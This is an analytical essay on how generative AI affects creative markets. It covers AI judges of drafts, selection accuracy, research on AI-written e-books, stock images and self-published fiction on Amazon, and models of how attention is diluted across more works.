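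At GPT-6.2 Astra's input price of $8 per million tokens, having the model read a 90,000-word novel costs about $1, plus the cost of its output. A person paid $40 an hour would cost $240. At these prices, a machine can make a better selection than a more accurate person because it can read many more novels. If a machine had a selection accuracy of only 0.35, its choice from 100 novels would average 0.88 standard deviations above the mean, for about $100 of reading. A person with an accuracy of 0.8 who read two novels for $480 would average 0.45. For long works, it might make sense to have a machine narrow the pile to two or three and a person read those.

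The evidence on how well machines judge is mixed. *InsightPro* (2026) compared model ratings with those of three human experts on 72 AI-generated research ideas. The experts' ratings correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's correlated with theirs at 0.59. If everyone's errors were independent, these correlations would imply a selection accuracy of about 0.75 for a single expert and 0.78 for the model. Both figures are probably too high, because experts in one field are likely to share some errors. Weaker models agreed with the experts less. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two model judges agreed with people on 72% to 77% of choices between pairs of research proposals, where guessing would give 50%.

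Fiction seems much harder to judge. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five AI models. Human readers and a model judge rated the stories for creativity without being told who had written them. The readers rated the two sets about equally, with averages of 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI ones. The model judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5.

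A judge that gives every AI draft the same mark doesn't help anyone choose among them. Asking it to compare stories in pairs might help, since it would then have to pick one. Its creativity ratings did vary on the human stories, and their rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.23, which would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.35 if the scores were normally distributed. For surprise, the rank correlation was 0.01. People closely associated creativity with novelty, originality and surprise, while the model's creativity ratings were tied most closely to how elaborate the story was. A publisher who relied on such a judge might end up with detailed but predictable stories.

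Using several machine judges helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had answers from 100 people, and the majority answer counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

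effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

The nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar judges would never raise the total above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes would have reached about 94%. On a separate task, choosing the better of two AI responses, the nine models were again worth about two votes. Human annotators did better on the same measure, at 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions.

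If nine judges each choose drafts with an accuracy of 0.5, their combined accuracy would be 0.87 if their errors were independent, but only 0.65 if the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. With 100 drafts, that lowers the quality of the chosen one from 2.17 standard deviations above average to 1.63. The comparison is rough because Kohli did not test creative work, and the nine models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current. Newer models may be more accurate, but greater accuracy would not by itself make their remaining errors independent. A human judge who makes different mistakes can therefore improve a machine panel's choices, even if they are no more accurate than its members.

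Hill also distinguishes evaluation, which checks a work against a criterion, from judgement, which decides which criteria matter, and authorisation, which commits the organisation to act. However accurately a program scored manuscripts for pace, someone at the publisher would still have to decide whether the list needs a slow novel, and someone would have to sign the contract. People could keep doing these tasks for a long time. But a publisher needs far fewer people to sign contracts than to read manuscripts, so these tasks would not replace all the work that cheap evaluation might remove.

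### How people learn to judge

Illustrators and writers usually learn to tell good work from bad by producing a lot of both. In *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy*, Saharan, Saharan and colleagues (2026) argue that people develop judgement through the difficulty of making things. A designer who draws a line and sees that it doesn't work learns something about the problem, and after enough failed lines can tell which will work. An image model produces a layout with most of those small decisions already made, so a beginner who starts with the model may never learn how to make them.

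In their paper, an imaginary enthusiast replies that people also learn from a disappointing output, because they have to work out what they wanted. A sceptic answers that they may be learning to manage the system instead of learning to draw. Both seem partly right. Choosing among drafts can be good practice for choosing, especially if beginners later find out which choices were good. It is probably worse practice for noticing that a picture could be improved in a way no draft has shown. That skill is opportunity judgement, which always gains from better tools in the 2025 model.

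Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, describes an economic mechanism with the same result. Junior staff have traditionally learned by doing simple paid work. If models take over that work, fewer juniors will gain the experience they need to become good evaluators, and checking work will later become more expensive. Cao cites a 16% relative fall in employment among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady.

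AI would produce that pattern if it replaced implementation skill and left judgement in demand, but the pattern does not show that anyone's judgement has declined. The figures cover many occupations, and other causes could explain part of the fall. Saharan and colleagues wrote a position paper that draws on their experience as practitioners and teachers. Neither paper compares the selection accuracy of people trained with AI and people trained without it.

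Jo and Raghavan offer limited evidence on this question. People with more experience of AI copied more of its text and produced less varied writing, and they did not seem to have found better ways to direct it toward original work. Using AI may weaken the habit of departing from a draft, or people who are happy with AI drafts may just use AI more often.

A shortage of new judges would at first raise the value of existing ones, so experienced art directors and editors could do well for years while fewer people entered the field. Their clients would find it hard to make up for the lost judgment by generating more drafts. A judge with an accuracy of 0.6 must review about 1,400 drafts to do as well as a judge with an accuracy of 0.8 reviewing 100. At 30 seconds per draft, that takes nearly 12 hours instead of 50 minutes.

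## What cheap entry does to the quality of works on offer

An art director who rejects 99 out of 100 drafts spares the public from sorting through them. When generating and publishing a work both cost almost nothing, people can put all 100 on sale and let the public choose. The average quality of the works on offer then falls. But readers choose only a few books that they expect to like, and those can improve even as the average falls.

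### How the best works can improve while the average falls

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) assume that the quality of new works is normally distributed, and that the number of works rises while their mean quality falls. The arithmetic is the same as for choosing the best of many drafts, but the 10th-best and 100th-best works also matter because readers have different tastes and read more than one book.

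Suppose the number of new works rises from 1,000 to 3,000 a month, and their quality is normally distributed with the same spread as before. The 100th-best work moves from the top 10% to the top 3.3%, or from 1.28 to 1.83 standard deviations above average. It is therefore better than the previous 100th-best work unless average quality falls by more than about 0.55 standard deviations.

| Rank | Quality among 1,000 works | Quality among 3,000, same mean | Fall in the mean that cancels the gain | Change if the mean falls by 0.4 |
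|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3.24 | 3.55 | 0.31 | −0.09 |
| 10th | 2.33 | 2.71 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| 100th | 1.28 | 1.83 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| 500th | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | +0.57 |

In the last column, the average work and the work at any given percentile are both 0.4 standard deviations worse. Yet the 100th-best book is better than before. Quality at the highest ranks rises least with extra entry, so it is the first to drop when the mean falls.

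In an illustration, Reimers and Waldfogel raise the number of works from 200,000 to 1 million and lower mean quality by 0.5. They present the 200th-best work as improving. With an exact normal distribution, its quality would fall slightly, from 3.09 to 3.04, and only works ranked roughly 750th or lower would improve.

The table is calculated as if every work, human or AI, came from the new, lower distribution. If AI works instead join human works that would have existed anyway, the work at each rank is at least as good as before, because no human work is removed. Suppose 2,000 AI works join 1,000 human works, with the same spread in quality and a mean one standard deviation lower. The overall mean falls by 0.67, more than the 0.55 in the table, but the 100th-best work improves from 1.28 to about 1.39, because about 23 of the AI works are better than the old 100th-best. If the AI works vary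 only half as much, practically none are that good, and the 100th-best work stays the same.

Cheap entry could make the best works on offer worse, mainly if human creators quit or lower their standards. It could also make them better, depending on how many of the new works are unusually good.

### Why unpredictable quality makes entry valuable

Publishers and record labels have always rejected most of what people offer them. If they could tell in advance which works would succeed, the rejected ones would be no loss. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) studied recorded music to estimate the value of new products when nobody can predict their quality. Digital recording and distribution let musicians release songs that no label would have paid for. These songs were worse on average, but some turned out to be good.

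Suppose musicians could record 3,000 songs, and labels can afford to release only the 1,000 they expect to be best. The 2,000 rejected songs include none of the 100 best if labels predict quality perfectly, about 67 if their predictions are no better than chance, and about 22 if their selection accuracy is 0.5. In that last case, cheaper entry brings listeners those 22 songs along with 1,978 that are not in the top 100.

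Reimers and Waldfogel, who build on this work, point out that digital distribution made songs cheaper to release without changing them, whereas generative AI changes both who writes books and what they write. The new books may therefore not resemble the ones that publishers used to reject.

The economists who host the podcast Justified Posteriors make a similar point in *The Economics of Book Slop*. They suspect that the quality of human books is heavy-tailed, with more extreme successes than in a normal distribution, and that AI makes it easier to write an adequate book but produces fewer outstanding ones. If so, a model that assumes a normal distribution would overestimate what AI adds at the top of the quality range.

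### New e-books on Amazon

Reimers and Waldfogel counted new English-language e-books released from 2020 to 2025 on Amazon, which has more than two-thirds of the global e-book market. Releases stayed at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. From the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, releases rose 9.1-fold in travel and 5.3-fold in self-help, but only 3.1-fold in romance and 1.3-fold in literature and fiction.

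The surge does not appear in other publishing records. The number of new books with an ISBN, the standard identifier that traditional publishers use, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. Most of the growth seems to come from people who self-publish on Amazon.

The researchers drew a random sample of 331,360 books and weighted it to represent all 10 million released in the period. They measured quality mainly by the number of people who had rated a book, which they used as a substitute for sales. In separate data on e-books from 2017 to 2022, the correlation between the logarithms of ratings and sales reached about 0.6 by seven months after publication. Older books have had longer to collect ratings. To adjust for this, the researchers recorded each book's ratings in February 2026 and again in April, worked out how fast ratings accumulate at each age, and projected every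 book's total to six years after release.

Average readership measures popularity, not literary merit. It could also fall simply because more books are competing for the same readers. There is little sign of that so far, since the average readership of books without detected AI stayed roughly constant.

They ran previews of about 1,000 words each, from 48,193 of the books, through an AI-text detector made by Pangram Labs. They counted a book as AI if the detector flagged any of its preview, though it usually flagged either all of the preview or none. The share of releases counted as AI was close to zero before 2023 and reached 53% in 2025. The number of books without detected AI stayed between about 1.2 million and 1.5 million a year.

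Average quality fell as releases rose. If a category's releases doubled relative to the others, its average new book received about 35% fewer ratings. But extra releases made no measurable difference at a given rank among the 200 most-rated new books in a category each month, and below 600th place, a doubling of releases more than doubled the number of ratings for the book at a given rank. This resembles the pattern in the model, where the highest ranks gain least.

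The paper's January 2026 version reported no change for the top 100, rather than the top 200. The two results may not conflict, because that version put ranks in groups of 100 and the later one used groups of 200.

The "top 200" is also a broad group, covering 72,000 books a year across 30 categories and 12 months. According to the January version, the median book at 100th place sells 686 copies in five years, and the median book at 1,000th place sells 57. These figures include loans through Amazon's subscription service. The improvement is therefore among books that sell dozens or hundreds of copies, and a reader who buys only bestsellers would not notice it.

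### Why AI books attract fewer readers

Within the same category and month, books with detected AI use received 61% fewer ratings than other books, and their average score was 0.2 stars lower.

Most of the difference comes from who uses AI. In eight narrower subcategories, the researchers followed authors from book to book. More than 40% of the books by people who first published after 2022 contained AI, compared with about 10% of those by returning authors, and the more successful returning authors used it least. In 2025, AI books in these subcategories received 78% fewer ratings than other books, but the gap was only 29% between books by the same author.

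A 29% gap still suggests that AI makes an author's books less appealing. But an author may use AI only for minor projects, such as a quick sequel, and write the ambitious ones without it.

The overall gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute this partly to better technology, but the evidence for that is weak. The gap between books by the same author fell from 35% to 29%, a change well within the margin of error, and it hardly changed after they accounted for the author's experience with AI. The data end in December 2025, so they do not cover books written with the much stronger models of 2026.

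Established authors, those who had first published between 2010 and 2022, released more books from 2024 onwards than before. Their output of books without AI stayed stable, according to the paper's current abstract, which appears under the new title *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*. This is close to the case in which AI works add to the human works on offer without displacing any.

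### Why the estimated gain to readers shrank

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay. In January 2026, they concluded that AI could raise it "by a quarter to a half". In their May 2026 revision, they put the gain at 7% for 2025, and they write in the current abstract that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly".

The May calculation takes all the new books in a year, removes the ones with detected AI, and works out how much value readers would lose. As long as new e-books are a small part of what people could read or do instead, the formula simplifies to roughly

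gain from AI books ≈ (1 ÷ other books' share of readership)^(1 − σ) − 1

Here σ (sigma) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely books substitute for one another. If σ is close to 1, readers see new books as near-replacements for the ones they already have, so extra titles add almost nothing. The researchers took a value of 0.443 from their earlier work. Working backwards from their estimates gives the share of readership that AI books must have had.

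| Year | New e-books | Share with detected AI | Implied share of readership | Gain to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 0.8% | 0.44% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 5.6% | 3.26% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 12% | 7.23% |

AI books were more than half of the titles in 2025 but had about an eighth of the readership. Sales records for self-published genre fiction also show AI books with a smaller share of sales than of titles, according to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026). The 7.23% gain for 2025 also depends on σ. It would be 3.19% with a σ of 0.75 and 9.82% with a σ of 0.25.

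The January version of *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* instead compared all the books released from 2020 to 2022 with all those released from 2023 to 2025, and attributed the whole difference to AI. If the number of books had not grown, readers would have lost 13% because of the lower quality. With the actual growth from 3.6 million books to 6.7 million, they gained 21%. They would have gained 24% if the earlier number had doubled and 53% if it had tripled, which is where "a quarter to a half" came from.

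The new comparison cannot fully explain the smaller figure. In May, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which publishes the working paper, issued a summary, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). The summary used the January comparison but put the gains at about 5% for the actual growth and 10% for a tripling. The 13% loss without growth was unchanged, which suggests that the researchers had lowered their estimate of the value of having more books, not of how good the books were. The summary does not give a reason.

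A change in how they handled unrated books may also have contributed. In January, they projected that only about a quarter of brand-new books with no ratings would still have none after five years. In May, they gave each unrated book a small expected number of ratings, based on how many such books received ratings between February and April. The newest books are the most likely to be unrated and to contain AI, so a generous projection would have inflated the gain from AI.

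The May comparison is better suited to isolating AI, but it could not have shown a loss. In the model, readers lose nothing by ignoring a bad book, so removing books can only make them worse off. The comparison also assumes that nobody would have written the AI books by hand, so it overstates the gain if some authors would have done so. The percentages apply only to each year's new e-books, and the gain is much smaller relative to everything a reader could choose, including older books.

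### Stock images, where quality rose and sellers left

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a marketplace where businesses and journalists pay a subscription to use a set number of pictures. In December 2022, the marketplace announced that it would accept AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Sellers had to label AI images and, because of copyright concerns, could not offer them in "editorial" markets, which cover news and pictures of real brands.

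That exception gave the researchers a control group. They collected 3.3 million images from 1,841 markets, each defined by a search term. A term such as "tennis ball" was open to AI images, while 395 brand names such as Starbucks were closed to them. The researchers compared the change in the open markets with that in the closed ones. For example, if new images had risen 50% in open markets and 20% in closed ones, the estimated effect of AI would have been a 25% increase (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25).

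The paper's introduction gives a 78% increase in new images and a 39% increase in sales, but these are changes in logarithms, which understate large increases. The table below converts the main results into ordinary percentages.

| Monthly outcome in markets open to AI | All images | Non-AI images only |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| Active sellers | +89% | −22% |
| Images sold | +48% | −32% |

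AI images therefore took some sales from other images but also added new sales. The number of sellers grew faster than sales, so the average seller sold less. An image counted as sold if at least one customer had used it, because the researchers could not see how often it sold.

The quality of new images rose slightly. To measure it, the researchers trained a program on images from before the policy to predict which would sell. When comparing an image that sold with one that didn't, the program scored the one that sold higher about 72% of the time. The average score of new images rose from 49.4 to about 49.9. Scores for non-AI images also rose a little, which suggests that the sellers who left were the weaker ones. Because the program was trained on older images, it may have missed appealing qualities that were new.

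The evidence on variety is less clear. The introduction reports a rise of 28% to 35%, depending on the measure. In the main results, a measure of how much a month's new images differ from one another rises by 0.005 from an average of 0.081, or about 6%. Both figures point to more variety, but non-AI images on their own became slightly less varied.

The closed markets are an imperfect control. Before the policy, 82% of new images in the closed, branded markets sold, compared with 24% in the open ones. Sellers might also have moved between the two. If some stopped photographing brands to make AI pictures of tennis balls, the closed markets would have shrunk and AI's effect would look larger than it was. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis using closed markets whose images were least like those in the open ones, and got similar results.

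### Why books and images turned out differently

The stock-image platform uses people and software to screen every image for technical quality and reject those that are too similar to existing ones. It suspends sellers who hide their use of AI and removes all their images. Buyers can filter images by AI label. Amazon limits how many books an author can upload in a day and requires authors to disclose AI-generated text to the company, but it does not share that information with readers.

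Reviewing books would cost more than reviewing stock images, because a book takes hours to check and an image takes seconds. Even so, a ten-minute look at each of 2025's 3.08 million new e-books would take about 513,000 hours, which at $40 an hour comes to $20.5 million, or less than $7 a book. A fee of that size would hardly affect someone who has spent a year on a novel, but it would be about five times the $1.30 it costs to generate one carefully with GPT-6 Luna.

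Pricing also differs. The image platform charges the same for every picture and gives the seller a third of the price, so a seller with very low costs can't win customers by undercutting others and has to offer pictures that buyers prefer. The fixed price does not necessarily protect human sellers, because it also guarantees a good margin to anyone who can make pictures for a few cents, which attracts more such sellers. On Amazon, authors set their own prices. The AI books in the sample cost an average of $7.94, compared with $16.46 for the others, though part of the gap reflects the kinds of book involved.

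The third difference is whether established creators left. Someone who needs a picture of a tennis ball may not care who made it, but a novelist's regular readers often care who wrote the book. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found a similar contrast on a site for anime- and manga-style art. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators who did not adopt AI as their main tool posted less. Comic artists, who have to keep a consistent style across pictures, were less affected.

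The findings may differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Goldberg and Lam counted sellers who posted non-AI images, so a photographer who switched entirely to AI would appear to have left. Reimers and Waldfogel counted all the books by established authors, whether or not they used AI.

The two studies also measured quality differently. The image study predicted it from how a picture looks, and the book study counted how many people rated a book. A well-written book that nobody notices therefore counts as a bad one, while an unnoticed picture can still get a high score. Some of the apparent difference between the markets could come from these measures.

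### Works for very small audiences

Most AI books have few readers, but a book can be worth making for a few readers if it costs little enough. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Slop Matters*, use this argument to defend slop, the derogatory word for cheap, low-effort AI content. They argue that many things people would enjoy are never made because the audience for each is too small to cover the cost. Their examples include a conversation with a simulated Power Ranger and a realistic picture of oneself walking on the moon.

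The $40,000 novel in the earlier example needed 8,000 buyers at $5 a copy to cover its cost. A novel that costs $104 to generate needs 21 buyers at the same price, if nobody spends time editing it. A mystery set in one village, or a guide to an obscure hobby, could find 21 buyers but never 8,000.

The image marketplace offers some support for this. The number of new images rose by about 160% in small markets (search terms with fewer than 374 images before the policy), compared with 85% in larger ones. The number of images sold rose by 63% in the small markets and 35% in the large ones. Buyers of unusual pictures apparently wanted more than photographers had been supplying. Goldberg and Lam found that the number of new non-AI images fell by 13% in small markets and 25% in large ones, even though they warn that human work is especially at risk in the small markets.

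Kommers and colleagues also argue that critics have been wrong about mass culture before. In 1939, the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's paintings as kitsch. Americans now call the songs the Great American Songbook, and Rockwell has a museum. These examples show that popular work can last, but people have forgotten most of the kitsch from that time. The songs and paintings were also popular from the start, unlike most AI books.

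Kommers and colleagues are less convincing when they ask why slop keeps spreading if it has so little value. When a work costs almost nothing to make, people will keep producing more for even a slim chance of a sale, so the spread of slop is weak evidence that anyone wants it. The January version of Reimers and Waldfogel's paper describes 36 authors who first published in 2024 or 2025 and already had at least 50 books in the eight subcategories. One had 456 titles with 37 ratings in total, and the other 35 authors' books had no ratings.

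### The effort of finding them

A book for a tiny audience benefits only the readers who find it. *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, calls a wider choice of middling books "a modest social gain", provided people can easily ignore the poor ones. The blogger reads many middling mysteries and thinks AI could have improved some of them.

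The earlier example of 1,000 human works and 2,000 AI works shows how much that condition matters. Suppose a reader is happy with anything at least as good as the work that ranked 100th before AI. Before AI, 100 of the 1,000 works met that standard, so a reader picking at random would look at ten on average to find one. With the AI works added, about 123 of the 3,000 meet it, and the average rises to about 24. There are 23% more good works, but finding one takes more than twice as long. At a minute per work and $40 an hour, the extra time costs about $10, which is more than the price of many e-books.

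But few readers pick at random. They follow authors they know, sort by sales or look at star ratings. A reader who can use these signals to skip nearly all the poor works benefits from the extra good ones with little downside. Reimers and Waldfogel suggest that star ratings may already help, since AI books score lower.

A new book has no ratings, so its first readers have to choose it without them. A first novel used to compete with 100,000 other new e-books a month and now competes with 300,000, many of which look professional from the cover and the first page. Ratings help later readers avoid bad books, and they help established authors most.

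Kommers and colleagues think AI reduces the effort of finding things, because people can have a model make exactly what they want instead of looking for it. That is true of a picture someone generates for their own use, but not of works people publish for strangers, who have to sort through them without knowing what the maker had in mind.

Buyers on the image platform could search by keyword and filter out AI images, and they still bought more pictures than before. But Goldberg and Lam infer that good non-AI images had become harder to find, because the non-AI images that sellers uploaded had improved while the ones that customers bought showed no detectable improvement. The two estimates are close enough that the difference could be chance.

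## How a fixed amount of attention is divided among more works

Tripling the number of new e-books doesn't give readers more time to read them. The economist Herbert Simon observed that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (Catovic, 2026) builds on that remark to model markets that have become cheap to enter. Dilution occurs when the time and money people spend on books, songs and pictures grow more slowly than the number of works, so that the average work gets less of both.

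### The arithmetic of dilution

If the number of works grows by a factor of a and total demand grows by a factor of b, the average work's audience changes by a factor of b/a. For example, if the number of novels triples and people read 20% more, the average novel's readership falls to 1.2 ÷ 3, or 40%, of its former level.

That average includes the new works, so it can fall steeply while human authors lose little. Their own position depends on

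change in the average human work's audience = b × (1 − m) ÷ h

where m is the share of demand that goes to AI works and h is the factor by which the number of human works has grown. Suppose 1,000 human novels share a million hours of reading a year, and 2,000 AI novels then arrive. Total reading rises by 5%, the AI novels take 10% of it, and human authors write as many books as before. The average novel's readership falls by 65%, from 1,000 hours to 350. The average human novel loses only 5.5%, from 1,000 hours to 945. Most of the fall in the overall average comes from AI novels that hardly anyone reads.

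A drop in revenue per work is therefore weak evidence of harm to human creators unless researchers track human works separately.

### Why some works lose more than others

Audiences have never divided their attention evenly among works. In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how a small difference in talent can produce an enormous difference in income. Unlike a dentist, who can treat only a limited number of patients, a singer can sell the same recording to everyone. If listeners prefer a slightly better singer and the price is the same, the second-best may sell very little.

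Popularity also feeds on itself through bestseller lists, recommendations and word of mouth. In Catovic's model, the new attention a work attracts is proportional to its appeal multiplied by its current attention raised to the power α (alpha). If α is zero, popularity makes no difference. If α is 0.5, a work that is four times as popular as an equally appealing rival attracts twice as much new attention. Once the market settles down, each work's attention is proportional to

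appeal^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

The table applies this rule to a large market in which the logarithm of appeal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one.

| α | Attention for a work with twice the appeal | Share held by the top 1% of works | Median work's attention, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as much | 9% | 61% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 times | 16% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 37% | 14% |
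| 0.65 | 7.2 times | 70% | 2% |

Catovic published simulations of the same rule, but their results don't follow from the stated inputs. For α = 0, he reports that the top 1% hold 4.8% of attention, about half of what the rule implies. He also gives more useful evidence from Apple's App Store, where the top 1% of publishers account for about 70% of downloads, as in the last row, and close to a quarter of apps have fewer than 100 downloads.

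A new work starts with almost no audience, so strong reinforcement protects established names from newcomers, whether human or AI. Taken literally, the rule means a work with no audience can never gain one, so something outside the model, such as an advertisement, has to bring in its first audience. Works also lose more of their audience to similar works, so a new romance takes more readers from other romances than from cookbooks.

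### What happens when anyone can enter

In the simplest version of Catovic's model, all works are equally good and

attention per work = A ÷ (B + z)

A is the total attention available, B is the number of works, and z is the number of works that would draw as much attention as everything else people could do. Catovic uses A = 10,000 and z = 100.

| Works | Attention per work | Total attention going to works |
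|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 9,091 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 9,901 |

The first tenfold increase in works draws people away from other activities and raises total attention by 82%. The second raises it by only 9%, so the new works mostly take attention from existing ones. How much AI works dilute a market therefore depends on how crowded it already was.

Catovic then assumes that people keep producing new works until the average work just covers its cost. If every novel cost $104 to produce, as in the earlier example, and sold for $5, new ones would keep appearing until the average novel had only 21 buyers. If there were more readers, more novels would appear until the average was 21 again.

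That result depends on every work having the same cost and quality. If human novels still cost $40,000 to produce, their authors would need almost 400 times the average readership to break even. Some writers have enough loyal readers to manage that. The model also assumes that people stop publishing when it no longer pays, but many write for pleasure, and some upload hundreds of titles that nobody buys. Average readership could therefore fall below 21.

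Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, add a cost that Catovic leaves out. In their model, AI works make everything harder to find, including human works. A buyer's benefit is

taste for quality × quality − price − β × ln(1 + η × volume of AI works)

They call the last term "information pollution". β (beta) measures how much the clutter bothers buyers, and η (eta) scales the volume. Suppose β is $1 and a novel costs $10. When η times the volume reaches 9, the clutter reduces each buyer's benefit by $2.30. A reader who values the novel at $12 stops buying it, while one who values it at $15 continues. If η times the volume rises to 99, the benefit falls by another $2.30, and the second reader still buys, but with only 39 cents of benefit left. Because the term is logarithmic, early growth in AI works harms buyers more than later growth of the same size.

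In this model, cheaper AI makes society better off if β is low, but if β is high, welfare rises at first and then falls as AI works multiply. Nobody has measured β, so the model cannot show which case applies. The model also assumes that every buyer has the same search cost, although someone waiting for a favourite author's next book barely searches.

Zhang and Zhang predict that creators of middling skill will lose most. They assume that AI can make anything up to a fixed quality ceiling for almost nothing, but nothing better. If the ceiling is 50, an illustrator whose best work reaches 55 must persuade clients to pay a human wage for the extra five points, and may give up or start using AI, while an illustrator at 80 can carry on. The ceiling is the weakest assumption, since models keep improving. Their simulation of 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers doesn't test whether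 the creators will survive, because the researchers chose settings in which some would survive and some would not.

### Self-published novels on Amazon

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, a July 2026 study by Chakrabarty, Liu, Ginsburg and Dhillon, looked for dilution in sales records. The researchers drew a random sample of self-published genre fiction, such as romance, mystery and fantasy, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They left out books with practically no sales, meaning those that never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million. The sample contained 14,419 e-books, and their daily sales up to June 2026 came from a large publisher's database.

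Chakrabarty and colleagues took a newer version of the AI detector that Reimers and Waldfogel used, ran it on full texts instead of previews, and sorted the books by how much of the text it flagged. The shares of sales and revenue cover each book's pre-orders and roughly its first 90 days on sale.

| AI text detected | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
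| Up to 25% of the book | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% ("substantial") | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with substantial AI text earned about half as much on average as books with none. But the most successful book with substantial AI text sold 80,431 copies in a year for $643,000, before Amazon's commission, and each of the top 15 such books took in at least $220,000. Those sales suggest that readers will accept a good deal from AI.

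The share of sales going to books with substantial AI text rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. By the end of the study, these books made up 31% of new entrants to the top 25 in their genres. Those rankings include only books in the study's sample, so reaching the top 25 is easier than reaching Amazon's bestseller lists.

In the study, the number of books that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, while revenue grew 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by 54%.

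Part of that growth is mechanical, because the sample contains only books published since January 2023. The first quarter includes at most three months of releases, and the last includes more than three years of them. Suppose 100 books come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. In the first quarter, 100 books earn $100,000. In the thirteenth, 1,300 books earn $220,000. Revenue per book has fallen by 83%, even though nothing about the market has changed. The 54% fall is therefore not a measure of dilution. Entry did speed up, however. The total number of books released grew 38.3-fold, almost three times what a steady rate would have produced.

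Comparing books at the same age avoids this problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that launch revenue per book that sold was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it was lower in seven of eight, so low-earning AI books cannot explain the whole decline by lowering the average.

The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where revenue per book rose by 35% for books without AI text. AI text arrived later in that genre than in any other and was least common there, which fits the dilution explanation. But this is only one genre, and a fashion for fantasy would produce the same pattern. Launch revenue also rose in 2024 for books with and without AI text, while AI books were multiplying, so something besides dilution must have been affecting sales.

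Authors who switched to AI left the no-AI group, which could have changed its average. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the more successful returning authors used AI least, which suggests that weaker earners were more likely to leave. Their departure should have raised the average for the books without AI text, so it is less likely to explain the decline.

Two further results are less persuasive. Books without AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places in the months and genres where books with substantial AI text were rarest, and about 63% where such books were most common. But AI books will take more of the top places when they make up more of the sample, even if no human book loses a reader. Books without AI text also had a smaller lead in genres where more titles belonged to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. The difference was 8.5 percentage points of sales. Subscribers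 pay nothing extra to try an unknown book, so AI books might well do better there, but the comparison covers only a handful of genres, which differ in other ways too.

### How authors can keep writing while each book earns less

Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors kept up their output of books without AI. Their revenue per book could still have fallen. An author who used to earn $10,000 a year from four novels and now earns $8,000 from four would show no change in a study of output and a 20% loss in a study of revenue. Many authors write for reasons other than money, and those who respond to lower income may do so slowly, since they may have started this year's novels last year.

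The two studies also covered different people. Established authors in the first study had published before 2023 and often had readers waiting for their next book. The second study included people publishing for the first time, who are more exposed if rankings and reputation protect established names, so newcomers could have suffered most of the loss.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that the average readership of books without detected AI stayed roughly constant. Their estimates imply that AI books had about 12% of the readership of new e-books in 2025. If the number of other new e-books was unchanged, total readership of new e-books had to rise by about 14% (1 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.14) for those other books to keep the same average readership. The extra readers could have come from older books or from other pastimes.

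Both findings could be right. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged across many kinds of book and estimated long-run readership, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues covered genre fiction and measured revenue soon after release. An average across all categories could hide losses in romance and mystery, and revenue can fall while readership holds steady if authors cut prices. For now, the evidence suggests that human authors' earnings in genre fiction have been diluted somewhat, though the size of the effect is uncertain, and there is little sign that they have stopped writing.

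### AI music on Deezer and Apple Music

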